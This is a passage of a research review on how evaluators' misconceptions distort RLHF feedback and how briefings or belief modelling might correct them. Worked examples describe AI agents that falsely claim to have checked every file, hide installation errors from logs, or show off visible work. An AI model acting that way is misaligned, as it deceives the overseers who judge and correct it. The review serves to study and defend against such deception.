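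An earlier version with 65 students, Shtulman and Valcarcel's *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), reports accuracy by subject. On average, students got 84% of the statements right when science and intuition agreed and 63% when they conflicted. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that naive theories are "suppressed, not supplanted". If learning science had overwritten the old theory, nothing would be left to interfere, and "air" should be as easy as "rocks".

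### Other explanations for slow answers

Poor learning of the science does not seem to fully explain the delay. In the 2011 version, students got only 47% of the conflicting statements about evolution right and 50% of those about mechanics, which is no better than guessing, so many of them probably still believed the naive theory in these subjects. But the delay remained in nine of the ten subjects when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. Scientific American also reports that the most accurate students in the 2012 study were especially slow on conflicting statements. If poor learning caused the delay, these students should have shown less of it.

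Experts show the delay too. Biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as alive than at classifying animals. Shtulman and Harrington found that adults with an average age of 65 were as accurate as students but had a larger delay, though some of the difference could be because older people answer more slowly in general. The delay also persisted among ten science professors, but most of the statements were outside any one professor's field.

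Words that rarely occur together could also slow people down, whatever theory they hold. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested this with 134 students. They counted how often each statement's subject and predicate, such as "mushrooms" and "alive", appeared in the same published documents. They also had students rate how well each subject fitted the naive theory, for example whether it moves by itself and has goals. The ratings explained 26% of the variation in response times, and the word counts only 5%. This favours competing theories as the explanation for the delay, although published documents are a rough guide to what people associate.

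*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015) raises a more general objection, that response times are poor evidence about mental processes because people also slow down when options are hard to tell apart. Some of the statements about science are difficult in themselves. A flame contains hot gas, so a well-informed student might hesitate over whether fire is composed of matter even if no childhood theory is influencing the answer.

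People with Alzheimer's disease provide evidence that doesn't depend on timing. They often judge the sun and the wind to be alive, as young children do, and rarely mention plants when asked for examples of living things. Healthy people of the same age don't make these mistakes. The patients may have kept the childhood theory all along or may be working it out again from how things look. Either way, they return to the old answer when they can no longer use the scientific one.

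In *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially or in parallel?*, Feeney and Travers tracked people's mouse movements as they answered 200 questions, to see whether intuitive theories influence people before scientific ones do. People were slower when the two theories conflicted, but the intuitive theory did not affect their movements any earlier than the scientific one. A developer therefore can't assume that an evaluator's first reaction comes from the misconception and that a short pause will fix it.

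### Teaching reduces the errors but not the delay

In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) ran two experiments to try to reduce the conflict. In one, 100 students judged 480 statements about life and matter. In the two-second gap after each statement, one group saw scientific images, such as a diagram of the forces on an object before a statement about weight. Another group saw everyday images, such as dumbbells, and a third saw only a cross.

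The scientific images raised the odds of a correct answer by about half but did not make students answer faster. They helped about as much with intuitive statements as with counterintuitive ones. The images may therefore have made students more careful in general, although Shtulman and Young think it more likely that the images brought the relevant science to mind.

In the other experiment, which provides stronger evidence, 138 students judged 240 statements, took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, and then judged 240 new statements. The tutorial on life explained what living things have in common and refuted the idea that being alive means moving by oneself, using algae and comets as examples. Each student's answers on the subject their tutorial did not cover served as a comparison.

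In the subject the tutorial covered, students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92%. The accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4 in that subject, but did not shrink in the other. Students answered faster with practice, but their speed improved no more in the tutorial's subject than in the other. After the tutorial, they still took about a tenth of a second longer to judge counterintuitive statements than intuitive ones.

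This result is encouraging for developers who brief evaluators, because they need the right verdict and can easily accept a delay of a tenth of a second. But the students took the second test immediately after the tutorial, and most had learned the same science at school years before. The tutorial may have worked partly by reminding them of it, and a briefing couldn't do that for evaluators who are learning about an AI system for the first time.

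### Two weeks after a refutation text

In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, Mason and Geller (2025) tested whether a correction lasts. They asked 95 students whether six common misconceptions about science were true. Each student then read refutation texts about three of them and ordinary explanatory texts about the other three. The two kinds of text were almost identical apart from the refutation. The students judged the same statements again immediately after reading and two weeks later.

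| Share of misconceptions that students accepted | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Ordinary text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

After two weeks, the refutation texts had kept about four fifths of their initial benefit and still worked clearly better than the ordinary texts. Some earlier studies also found that the benefit lasted, but in others people returned to their original beliefs. Mason and Geller excluded 33 of the 128 people they recruited, including those who didn't finish both sessions. The rest saw the same statements three times, which may have helped them remember the answers.

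Students also rated how surprising they found each text. Among those who started with the misconception, each extra point of surprise on the five-point scale nearly tripled the odds of rejecting the misconception immediately afterwards and nearly doubled them after two weeks. Confusion did not predict either result. Refutation texts surprised students more than ordinary texts did, but the coefficients in the analysis suggest that surprise accounted for less than a fifth of their advantage.

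The experiment did not vary surprise independently, so it can't show that surprise causes people to change their minds. Someone who reads carefully enough to notice a contradiction may be more surprised and more likely to learn. A prediction test would be an easy way to surprise evaluators, but a developer should check whether that helps.

### Information that people know is false

Misconceptions can also come from something a person has just read. In a standard experiment, people read that a fire broke out near a cupboard full of paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many remember the correction but still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. A simple retraction typically only halves the number of references to the false information.

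An evaluator might read in an AI agent's report that it checked every file, see from the log that it didn't, and still rate the work higher than if they had never read the claim. Showing them the log first might therefore be safer than correcting the report afterwards. Rewording the correction may not help much, since Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, found across four experiments that a correction's format made little difference to how much people continued to rely on misinformation.

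A widely cited 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seems to suggest that correcting scientific misinformation hardly works at all. It included 205 effects from 60,861 people and reported an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. Chan and Albarracín later found coding mistakes, and the corrected version has 245 effects from 75 studies and an average of 0.11, still not significant. Simmons (2025) discusses the corrected figures in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada.

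But this average combines two comparisons. The correction effect compares people who read only a false claim with people who read the claim and then a correction. The persistence effect compares the corrected group with people who never saw the claim. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a negative sign and averaged the two.

Suppose people rate a false claim as 20% likely if they have never read it, 60% after reading it and 40% after a correction. The correction effect is 20 points and the persistence effect is −20, so they average zero, even though the correction removed half of the claim's influence. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attribute the null result to this averaging. When Simmons separated the two effects, he found 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence.

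In their reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they chose the combined measure partly because most experiments measured only one of the two effects. They put the correction effect at 0.39 and say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. They also point out that studies with ineffective corrections seem to be missing from the literature, so the true effect may be smaller. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies differ too much. It is still reasonable to conclude that corrections usually help and that some of the false belief usually remains.

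Researchers now mostly think that a correction rarely strengthens people's belief in the false claim, and that this "backfire effect" is small when it occurs. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) describes five experiments in which Wood and Porter gave 10,100 people corrections of 52 statements and did not find backfire for any of them. A developer therefore has little reason to fear that stating a misconception in a briefing will strengthen it.

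Corrections that fade are a more realistic problem. *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* argues that fact checks usually make people's beliefs more accurate, but that the gains often fade or are undone when politicians and the media repeat false claims. Evaluators of AI agents may face similar repetition, because they can spend all day reading agents' confident reports that the work is complete.

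### Labelling quickly, days after a briefing

These experiments mostly tested students on science and readers on false news, so applying their results to people who evaluate AI is an inference. Dandekar et al. and Shaheen et al. did test how information about a system affects people's feedback, but they collected that feedback soon after showing people the videos or messages, so their results don't show what evaluators would do a week later.

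A correction could be harder to apply during labelling than in these tests. Mason and Geller showed students each misconception and asked whether it was true, which reminded them of what they had read. An evaluator comparing two reports gets no such reminder and has to remember that a report can be wrong. Someone who labels quickly for hours may stop thinking about it, especially when tired. A short reminder next to each task, or a display that puts the log beside the report, would reduce the need to remember.

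A partial correction may still be enough for training. Suppose that all evaluators with the misconception, and no others, choose a report that falsely claims a complete review over one that admits a gap. If the misconception were as common as in Mason and Geller's refutation condition, 61% would choose the false report before the briefing, 21% straight afterwards and 29% two weeks later. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, the honest report would score about 0.4 points lower than the false one before the briefing, 1.3 points higher straight afterwards and 0.9 points higher two weeks later.

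Because the formula combines many people's choices, training would then still favour honesty, though less strongly than at first. On the same figures, a developer who relies on one person to approve a system would have a 29% chance of choosing someone who still has the misconception.

Testing evaluators straight after a briefing will probably make the briefing look more effective than it is. Developers could wait some days, then mix check items into ordinary work done at normal speed, using the same design as Shtulman and Valcarcel. The misconception and the truth would lead to the same verdict on some items, such as an accurate report of good work, and to opposite verdicts on others, such as an impressive report that the log contradicts. If evaluators start making more mistakes only on the items where the verdicts differ, the old belief is probably affecting their judgments again, and they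 need another briefing. If they make more mistakes on both kinds, they may just need a break.

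## Trials of teaching evaluators about AI systems

Some researchers have taught people about an AI system or how to judge one, which tests briefings more directly than studies of science lessons or news corrections do. In most of these trials, people learned where a system tended to fail and then decided whether to accept its answers. In another, people learned a rule for comparing clips, and the researchers trained a simulated vehicle on their choices.

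### Teaching people to choose as the formula predicts

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the formula that RLHF assumes, rather than look for a better formula, as researchers usually do.

They mainly worked with partial return (the points within a clip) and regret (the shortfall from the best possible play). In their example, a vehicle on a grid loses a point for each move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 points for reaching its goal. Suppose that it starts four moves from the goal and that each clip shows three moves:

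| | Detour to a coin | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Points within the clip (partial return) | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 7 | 1 |
| Best possible final score | −2 − 7 + 50 = 41 | −3 − 1 + 50 = 46 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

If people judge by partial return, the formula predicts that 73% will choose the detour, because it scores one point more. If they judge by regret, over 99% will choose the direct route.

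Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to influence people's choices:

- **Showing the number.** Next to each clip, 39 people saw its partial return and 43 saw its regret, while a control group of 42 saw neither. No one told them to use the numbers. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the true rewards, which RLHF is supposed to discover.
- **Training.** Ten people learned to work out partial return, and ten learned to compare clips by the best possible final score, which amounts to judging by regret. They practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on 12 of them, and then labelled 50 new pairs without help. A control group of ten had no such training.
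- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). Each group had nine people.

### Effects on the labels and on the trained vehicle

The researchers measured how often people's labels matched the formula they were meant to follow. They also fitted reward functions to batches of labels, using the same formula, and had a simulated vehicle maximise each one. They counted how often the vehicle drove almost perfectly, meaning that its score was over 90% of the way from the score of random driving to the best possible score.

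| Method | Formula | Matching labels, control group | Matching labels, influenced group | Vehicle compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
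| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Showing people the number clearly changed their labels, and so did training them. Rewording the question had a smaller effect for partial return and no significant effect for regret. In one version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count lucky outcomes there, but it brought their choices closer to regret, which ignores luck.

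A higher share of matching labels did not always lead to better driving. Training in partial return raised that share by more than 20 percentage points, but near-perfect driving became less common. The paper's conclusion that all the training produced better reward functions is wrong in this case.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace the problem to the clips. Suppose the fitting program wrongly adds two points to every move. If both clips in a pair have three moves, each gains six points, so the predicted choices stay the same and the error can't be detected from the labels. But each move now earns a point instead of costing one, so the vehicle does best by driving around forever. Comparisons with a clip that reaches the goal early would reveal the error. When the researchers added 50 artificial labels for such comparisons, the results improved.

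Missing clips can't fully explain the result, because the control group labelled the same pairs and its vehicle did better. Untrained people tend to judge by regret, so their labels contain information about what happens after the clip. Labels from people trained in regret also worked well when the program assumed partial return, possibly because those labels directly indicated which moves were best. Teaching people to ignore what happens after the clip may have removed information that the program used, even though it wasn't designed to.

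These results come from very few people. The statistical tests treated the roughly 500 labels in each training group as separate observations, although they came from only ten people, which makes the effects on labels look more certain than they are. For the vehicle's results, the researchers compared curves without a statistical test. They also excluded and replaced people who failed checks of understanding and attention. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. These checks came after the training, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they had learned.

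People also followed a rule that they only partly accepted. Those trained in partial return averaged 4.2 when asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those trained in regret averaged 6.3 for the rule they were taught. So a developer who sees labels change after a briefing can't assume that evaluators' opinions have changed too.

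### When regret training did not carry over

A developer would usually have to train evaluators on one task and then use their judgments on another. To test whether training transfers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new groups of ten on the delivery game and then collected their labels on a space game with different rewards. Training on partial return transferred, with 86.3% of labels matching partial return, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Training on regret made no difference (72.6% of labels matched regret, compared with 72.9% in the control group).

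Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game left people too tired to apply the rule. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial return group 1.2. The regret group also rated their ability to calculate regret lower than the partial return group rated theirs to calculate partial return (4.6 compared with 6.0). Neither rating differed significantly between the groups when people stayed with the delivery game.

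This is fairly weak evidence of fatigue, because 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. A simpler explanation fits the ratings of ability equally well. People may not have known the new game well enough to find the best route from wherever the clip ends, which they must do to work out regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that untrained people already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation.

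The vehicle trained on the regret group's labels did better in the new game than the control group's vehicle, even though the regret group's labels matched the formula no more often. With ten people in each group, this could be chance, or training the people may have improved their labels in a way that the share of matches doesn't measure.

### What a lesson in judging leaves out

These experiments taught people how to compare clips but not what the vehicle could do. All participants learned the true rewards and the rules of the game beforehand, and the researchers excluded those who did not understand them. The training therefore had no known misconception about the system to correct.

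Regret training could teach people the misconception that the vehicle will drive perfectly after the clip ends, because it tells them to use the best possible final score. An evaluator who applied this rule to Dandekar and colleagues' cliff road would choose the dangerous route. The experiments didn't test whether people can instead learn to estimate the score the finished system is likely to get.

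The results may also apply less to chat assistants than to systems that carry out long tasks. Evaluators of chat assistants mostly compare single answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the formulas largely coincide for a single step. They expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks.

### Teaching people where a system fails

Other researchers have taught people about a system's strengths and weaknesses before asking them to work with it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used questions about passages from Wikipedia. Their simulated AI always answered correctly on some topics and always wrongly on others. People worked through nine teaching examples in four steps:

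1. They answered the question themselves or let the AI answer it.
2. They saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. They saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of similar questions, to show how far the lesson applied.
4. They wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI, which they could look at again later.

An algorithm chose the examples by repeatedly adding the one that should prevent the most mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues proved that a set chosen this way gives at least 63% of the improvement of the best possible set of the same size. The proof assumes that people apply each example to similar cases as the researchers' mathematical model predicts, but many participants didn't.

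Only 25 of the 50 people who had this lesson wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at questions about musicians, and the other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a comparison lesson without the contrasting examples and the word list, 14 of 50 people wrote accurate rules. People were randomly assigned to the lessons, so this is good evidence that the way a lesson presents examples affects what people learn.

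The teaching did not improve overall performance. On 15 new questions, the taught group's final answers scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their wording matched the correct answers, and the untaught group's scored 57.6. The taught group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8). The comparison was somewhat unfair to the taught group, because the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

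People who wrote accurate rules scored about nine points higher than those who didn't (62.8 versus 53.5). Understanding the system correctly may have helped them, but people who can work out a rule from examples may also be better at answering questions. Even people who wrote accurate rules often failed to follow them.

### Giving people the rule

In a later trial, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) told people the rules directly (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*). They first recorded when people relied on an AI and how well those people did without it. A program then looked for groups of similar cases where people's habits led to mistakes. A language model described each group and revised the description to account for counterexamples. One description first covered highways at night in various kinds of weather, and the model later added that the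 roads were uncongested.

In the lessons, people tried a case from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. They repeated the cases they got wrong. In effect, the researchers identified people's mistaken habits before trying to correct them, although they recorded people's actions rather than their beliefs.

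The results differed between two tasks:

| | Traffic lights in blurred pictures | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped significantly with traffic lights (p = 0.042), but only by about one more correct answer in 20 pictures. People also used the AI's answer more often after the lessons, in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%. Everyone had already read a card describing the AI, including its average accuracy, so the trial measured what lessons add to a short factual briefing.

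It is less clear that the rules themselves caused the improvement. People who practised on examples from another method, without the descriptions or recommendations, scored 80.4%. They did not do significantly better than people who had no lessons, but their score was close to the 82.6% of people who had the rules.

The AI for the multiple-choice questions was GPT-3.5, which was much better than people at the task and gave one-sentence explanations that sometimes expressed uncertainty. Mozannar and colleagues think this is why the lessons had no effect. Current models are far stronger, so lessons about when to overrule the AI may be even less useful on questions like these. Lessons are more likely to help when evaluators can do the task well enough to correct the system.

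### Putting the information beside the task

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) showed people information about the AI during the task instead of in a lesson beforehand. Their 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite pictures or identified birds. One group worked alone, another saw answers from a mock AI, and a third saw those answers plus a short warning on the kinds of items where the AI did badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

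The researchers told both groups with the AI that it was 90% accurate, although it got only 73% of these items right. People therefore overestimated it at first, and the warnings helped most clearly by correcting the resulting mistakes. The AI misidentified two similar kinds of woodpecker four times out of five. On these, people who saw only its answers did worse than people working alone, but the warnings removed this disadvantage.

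Overall, people with the AI and the warnings did significantly better than people working alone in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite picture task, where people working alone already got about 90% right. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings in any of the three tasks, so the trial gives only limited support for adding warnings.

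Some people also failed to use information that should have helped. The warning gave the AI's accuracy as 20% for reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each review was either genuine or fake, so always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. The warnings made no significant difference on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to overrule the AI. A briefing may therefore need to include what to do as well as how often the system is wrong.

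Showing people advice during the task can also hinder them. In the trial with learned rules, showing the recommendations without the lessons lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 75.0% to 69.8%, though the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The recommendations also added about six seconds per question.

The warnings did not change how helpful or trustworthy people rated the AI, or how willing they were to use it again. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) studied tutorials about an AI that detects fake reviews and found that guidelines and a statement of the AI's accuracy also had no significant effect on trust. Participants found the tutorial useful but couldn't understand why certain words suggested that a review was fake. They had learned a list of signs without an explanation that would help them with a new case.

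*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how lessons in machine learning affect people's reliance on models. Such general knowledge could remain useful after a product update, but evaluators would still need to learn where a particular system fails.

### From a lesson to a better system

For a briefing to improve a system, it has to change what evaluators believe, the new belief has to improve their feedback, and training on that feedback has to improve the system's behaviour. The trials measured different parts of this chain:

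| Trial | What people learned | Belief | Reliance on the AI | Accuracy of judgment | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A rule for comparing clips | No | No | No, only agreement with the rule | Yes |
| Mozannar and colleagues (2021) | Topics where the AI fails | Yes, from written rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mozannar and colleagues (2023) | Rules for using or ignoring the AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
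| Cabrera and colleagues | The AI's accuracy on difficult items | No | Only indirectly | Yes | No |

There is good evidence, including the trial with written rules, that information can change beliefs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that how people are introduced to language models affects what they believe about them. Shaheen and colleagues' trial with messages about slippery ground also linked beliefs to feedback.

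The evidence that teaching makes judgments more accurate comes from people who were using an AI's answers rather than training it. The tasks are similar, since an evaluator also has to notice when an answer is wrong. But average accuracy is not enough to predict what a system will learn. If a briefing corrects scattered mistakes but leaves one shared misconception, evaluators will get more answers right while still rewarding the same bad behaviour. People may also judge differently when they know their answers will train a system, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which they did.

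Only Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a system on feedback from the people they taught, and they taught a rule for judging instead of correcting a belief. None of these trials followed the same people from a corrected misconception to a system trained on their feedback. Combining results from separate trials can't make up for this, because success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. People wrote accurate rules and then ignored them, and labels that matched a formula more closely produced a worse vehicle.

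A complete trial could start with a prediction test to find a misconception that evaluators share, such as the belief that an agent's report is a record of its work. The researchers would randomly assign evaluators to read either a text refuting the misconception or an ordinary text with the same facts, then repeat the test some days later. Both groups would then compare agents' work, and the researchers would train several copies of a small model on each group's judgments, since results can vary between training runs. Finally, they would check the new agents' reports against their logs, so that the measure of success didn't depend on evaluators' beliefs.

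## Allowing for the false belief instead of changing it

Until someone runs such a trial, developers can't be sure that teaching evaluators leads to a better system. But they may be able to train a system well on feedback from people who still have misconceptions. Belief modelling is one way to do this if the developer already knows what the evaluators believed. A developer might also infer those beliefs from the feedback, or show evaluators what the system's behaviour would lead to so they don't have to guess.

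### Solving for what the evaluator values

Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, which are the properties an evaluator cares about. Their belief model needs three lists:

- λ(ξ) gives the strength of each feature that a piece of behaviour, ξ, really has.
- ε(o) gives the strengths that the evaluator believes are there after seeing o, which may be all of the behaviour or only part of it.
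- R gives the weight of each feature, meaning how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it.

The true value of the behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, and the evaluator's rating is the same sum over the features they believe are there:

G(ξ) = Σ λ_i(ξ) × R_i  (true value)

G_O(o) = Σ ε_i(o) × R_i  (rating)

A false belief changes what evaluators think they are looking at but not what they want, so the weights are the same in both sums. A developer who knows the ratings and the beliefs can therefore solve for the weights and apply them to what really happened.

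Suppose an evaluator rates two AI agents' file reviews and cares about how many files each agent read and how clear its report is. The first agent falsely claims to have read all ten files, and the evaluator believes it.

| | Files read | Files the evaluator thinks the agent read | Clarity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 4 | 10 | 1 | 23 |
| Review B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 19 |

If a is the weight of one file and c the weight of one point of clarity, the ratings give 10a + c = 23 and 5a + 3c = 19, so a = 2 and c = 3. Review A is actually worth 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 and Review B is worth 19, so the review the evaluator rated lower is better by their own values. A developer who ignored the false belief would put 4 in the first equation instead of 10, get a ≈ 7.1 and c ≈ −5.6, and conclude that the evaluator dislikes clear reports.

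In this case the developer doesn't need to know the belief exactly. If they thought the evaluator had credited the agent with eight files, they would calculate about 12.5 for Review A, still well below Review B. But Lang and Forré have no general result on how much harm an error about the belief can do, and they leave an approximate theory to future work.

### When the ratings leave the weights open

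Sometimes the equations have many solutions. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who misses a security flaw in some code. In a version with two features, w is the weight of code that works and f is the weight of a security flaw. The evaluator is given working code with one flaw, notices only that it works, and rates it 5. This gives w + 0 × f = 5, so w is 5 but f could be any number, such as −8, 0 or +10. A developer who happened to choose +10 would train the system to write insecure code. More ratings won't help if the evaluator never notices a flaw.

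One different case can be enough to find f. Suppose the evaluator does spot the flaw in another working program and rates it −3. Then w + f = −3, and since w is 5, f is −8. The developer can now correct the earlier rating from 5 to −3, even though the evaluator still hasn't noticed the flaw in that program.

Lang and Forré call a belief model "complete" when the ratings settle the true value of all possible behaviour. In symbols, the condition is

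ker(E) ∩ V ⊆ ker(Λ).

E turns a list of weights into the ratings an evaluator would give, and Λ turns it into true values. The kernel of either map, written ker, is the set of weights that the map turns into zero everywhere, and V is the set of weights the developer considers possible. In words, any change to the weights that leaves every rating the same must also leave every true value the same. Changing f in the example keeps the rating at 5 but changes the true value of insecure code, so the example's model is incomplete.

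A model is certain to be complete if the developer can build the real features of any behaviour by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed features:

λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) × ε(o), summed over the cases the evaluator rated.

For the file reviews, 0.28 × (10, 1) + 0.24 × (5, 3) gives (4, 1), the actual contents of Review A. Applying the same weights to the ratings, 0.28 × 23 + 0.24 × 19, gives the review's true value of 11. For the first program, the evaluator's belief is (1, 0), and no multiple of it gives (1, 1), which is working code with a flaw.

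So evaluators can misjudge many cases, but for each important feature, there must be some case where they believe it is present. If the developer knows what the evaluator believed, a rating based on an imagined flaw is as useful as one based on a real flaw. Knowledge about people's values can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a developer needs a child's ratings of four stories to find the weights of four features. If the developer already knows that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three stories are enough.

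### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* uses an earlier version of this idea, in which the evaluator's belief is a set of probabilities for everything that could have produced what they saw. The evaluator rates what they saw by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by probability. In one example, an agent installs software and can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. An empty log could mean that the agent stopped early or that it hid an error.

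Suppose that stopping is worth 0, a failed installation is worth −5, and the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure. They will rate the empty log 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Ordinary RLHF uses that rating as the value of whatever the agent did, so the penalty for hiding a failure is only a tenth of the penalty for showing it. A developer who knows the 10% figure can divide −0.5 by 0.1 to recover the −5.

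An evaluator's slight suspicion that errors may be hidden is therefore enough in theory but not much use in practice, because the division magnifies any error in the rating. If the evaluator's rating is off by 0.1, the recovered value is off by 1. If they had put the chance of a hidden error at 1%, the recovered value would be off by 10, and if they had never suspected one, the developer would learn nothing.

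The same analysis also finds a failure called "overjustification", where a system gives up some real value to make its good work more visible. A child who vacuums only the rooms where their parents are sitting does something similar. Allowing for the evaluator's belief would help here too, because training could then reward good work that no one saw.

Lang and Forré generalise this model because they find it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Features are closer to how people think, but a developer still has to find out which features people use.

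### A model that only has to cover the truth

No developer has a full list of the features that evaluators care about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model "covers" another if, for any weights in the second, there are weights in the first that give the same ratings and the same true values. If the developer's model is complete and covers the evaluator's real model, the developer will recover the correct values without knowing the real model.

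For instance, a developer might count code files and documentation files separately, although the evaluator only cares about the total. The developer's model covers the evaluator's because it can give both kinds of file the same weight. But it has three unknown weights, so ratings of two reviews are no longer enough. In general, a more flexible model is more likely to cover the truth but less likely to be complete.

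Their proposal for building such a model in practice uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. As a foundation model reads something, it produces a long list of internal numbers, and these would serve as the features. The method would work as follows:

1. Run the model on what the evaluator saw, in a form that matches the evaluator's understanding, and record its internal numbers.
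2. Find the weights that best turn these numbers into the evaluator's ratings.
3. Run the capable model on the full record of what happened, and apply the same weights to its internal numbers.

Getting the model to match the evaluator's understanding is the hard part. If evaluators lack only information, the developer can hide the same information from the model. If they also lack skill, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

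No one has tested the proposal, and Lang and Forré call this part the most speculative. Some research suggests that models represent many human concepts in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. But other research finds that a model's internal numbers can show whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is wrong. A model that imitates a fooled evaluator's answers may therefore still represent the flaw the evaluator missed. An earlier version of the model may also not share human blind spots, since it could be weak at tasks people find easy. Lang and Forré suggest testing the method first with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are already known, which would at least show whether it works when its assumptions hold.

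### Inferring the belief and the values together

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) try to infer evaluators' beliefs from the same ratings that reveal their values. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors. A user who doesn't know this will give it a low rating for skipping the living room, and a standard method might conclude that the user doesn't want the other rooms cleaned.

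The method uses an accurate model of how the robot works and searches for a combination of values and beliefs that explains the evaluator's ratings. For each combination it tries, it computes how an evaluator with those values and beliefs would expect the robot to act, predicts ratings from that, and adjusts the combination to fit the real ratings better. The predicted rating is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities the evaluator would have assigned to the robot's actions. If the highest rating is 5 and the evaluator would have assigned the robot's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is 5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 3.

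Gong and Zhang first tested this on a seven-by-seven grid, with simulated evaluators who thought the up and down controls were reversed. The learned rewards were 12.2 units from the true ones, compared with 26.7 for a version that assumed the evaluators' beliefs were correct. That version learned roughly the opposite of what the evaluators wanted.

They then asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee and may use an umbrella in the rain. Some people saw a humanoid robot and others saw one on wheels. Before watching it, people expected the humanoid to be more likely to spill the coffee while holding an umbrella (3.58 compared with 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had made it less likely to spill than the wheeled robot. People also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83). The method recovered both differences from the ratings, but the version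 that assumed people's beliefs were correct wrongly indicated that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only 12 people in each group gave valid responses, each rating seven demonstrations. The study also compared two groups, but a developer who wants to correct one evaluator's feedback needs to know what that person believes.

The method also can't always distinguish false beliefs from unusual values, because both can produce the same feedback. Gong and Zhang assume they know how people turn beliefs and values into ratings, and argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result therefore doesn't apply directly. They accept that several combinations of beliefs and values may still fit the feedback, and that the choice between them depends on prior assumptions. The inferred beliefs could be wrong if evaluators rate the robot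 by its results rather than by how closely it matches their expectations.

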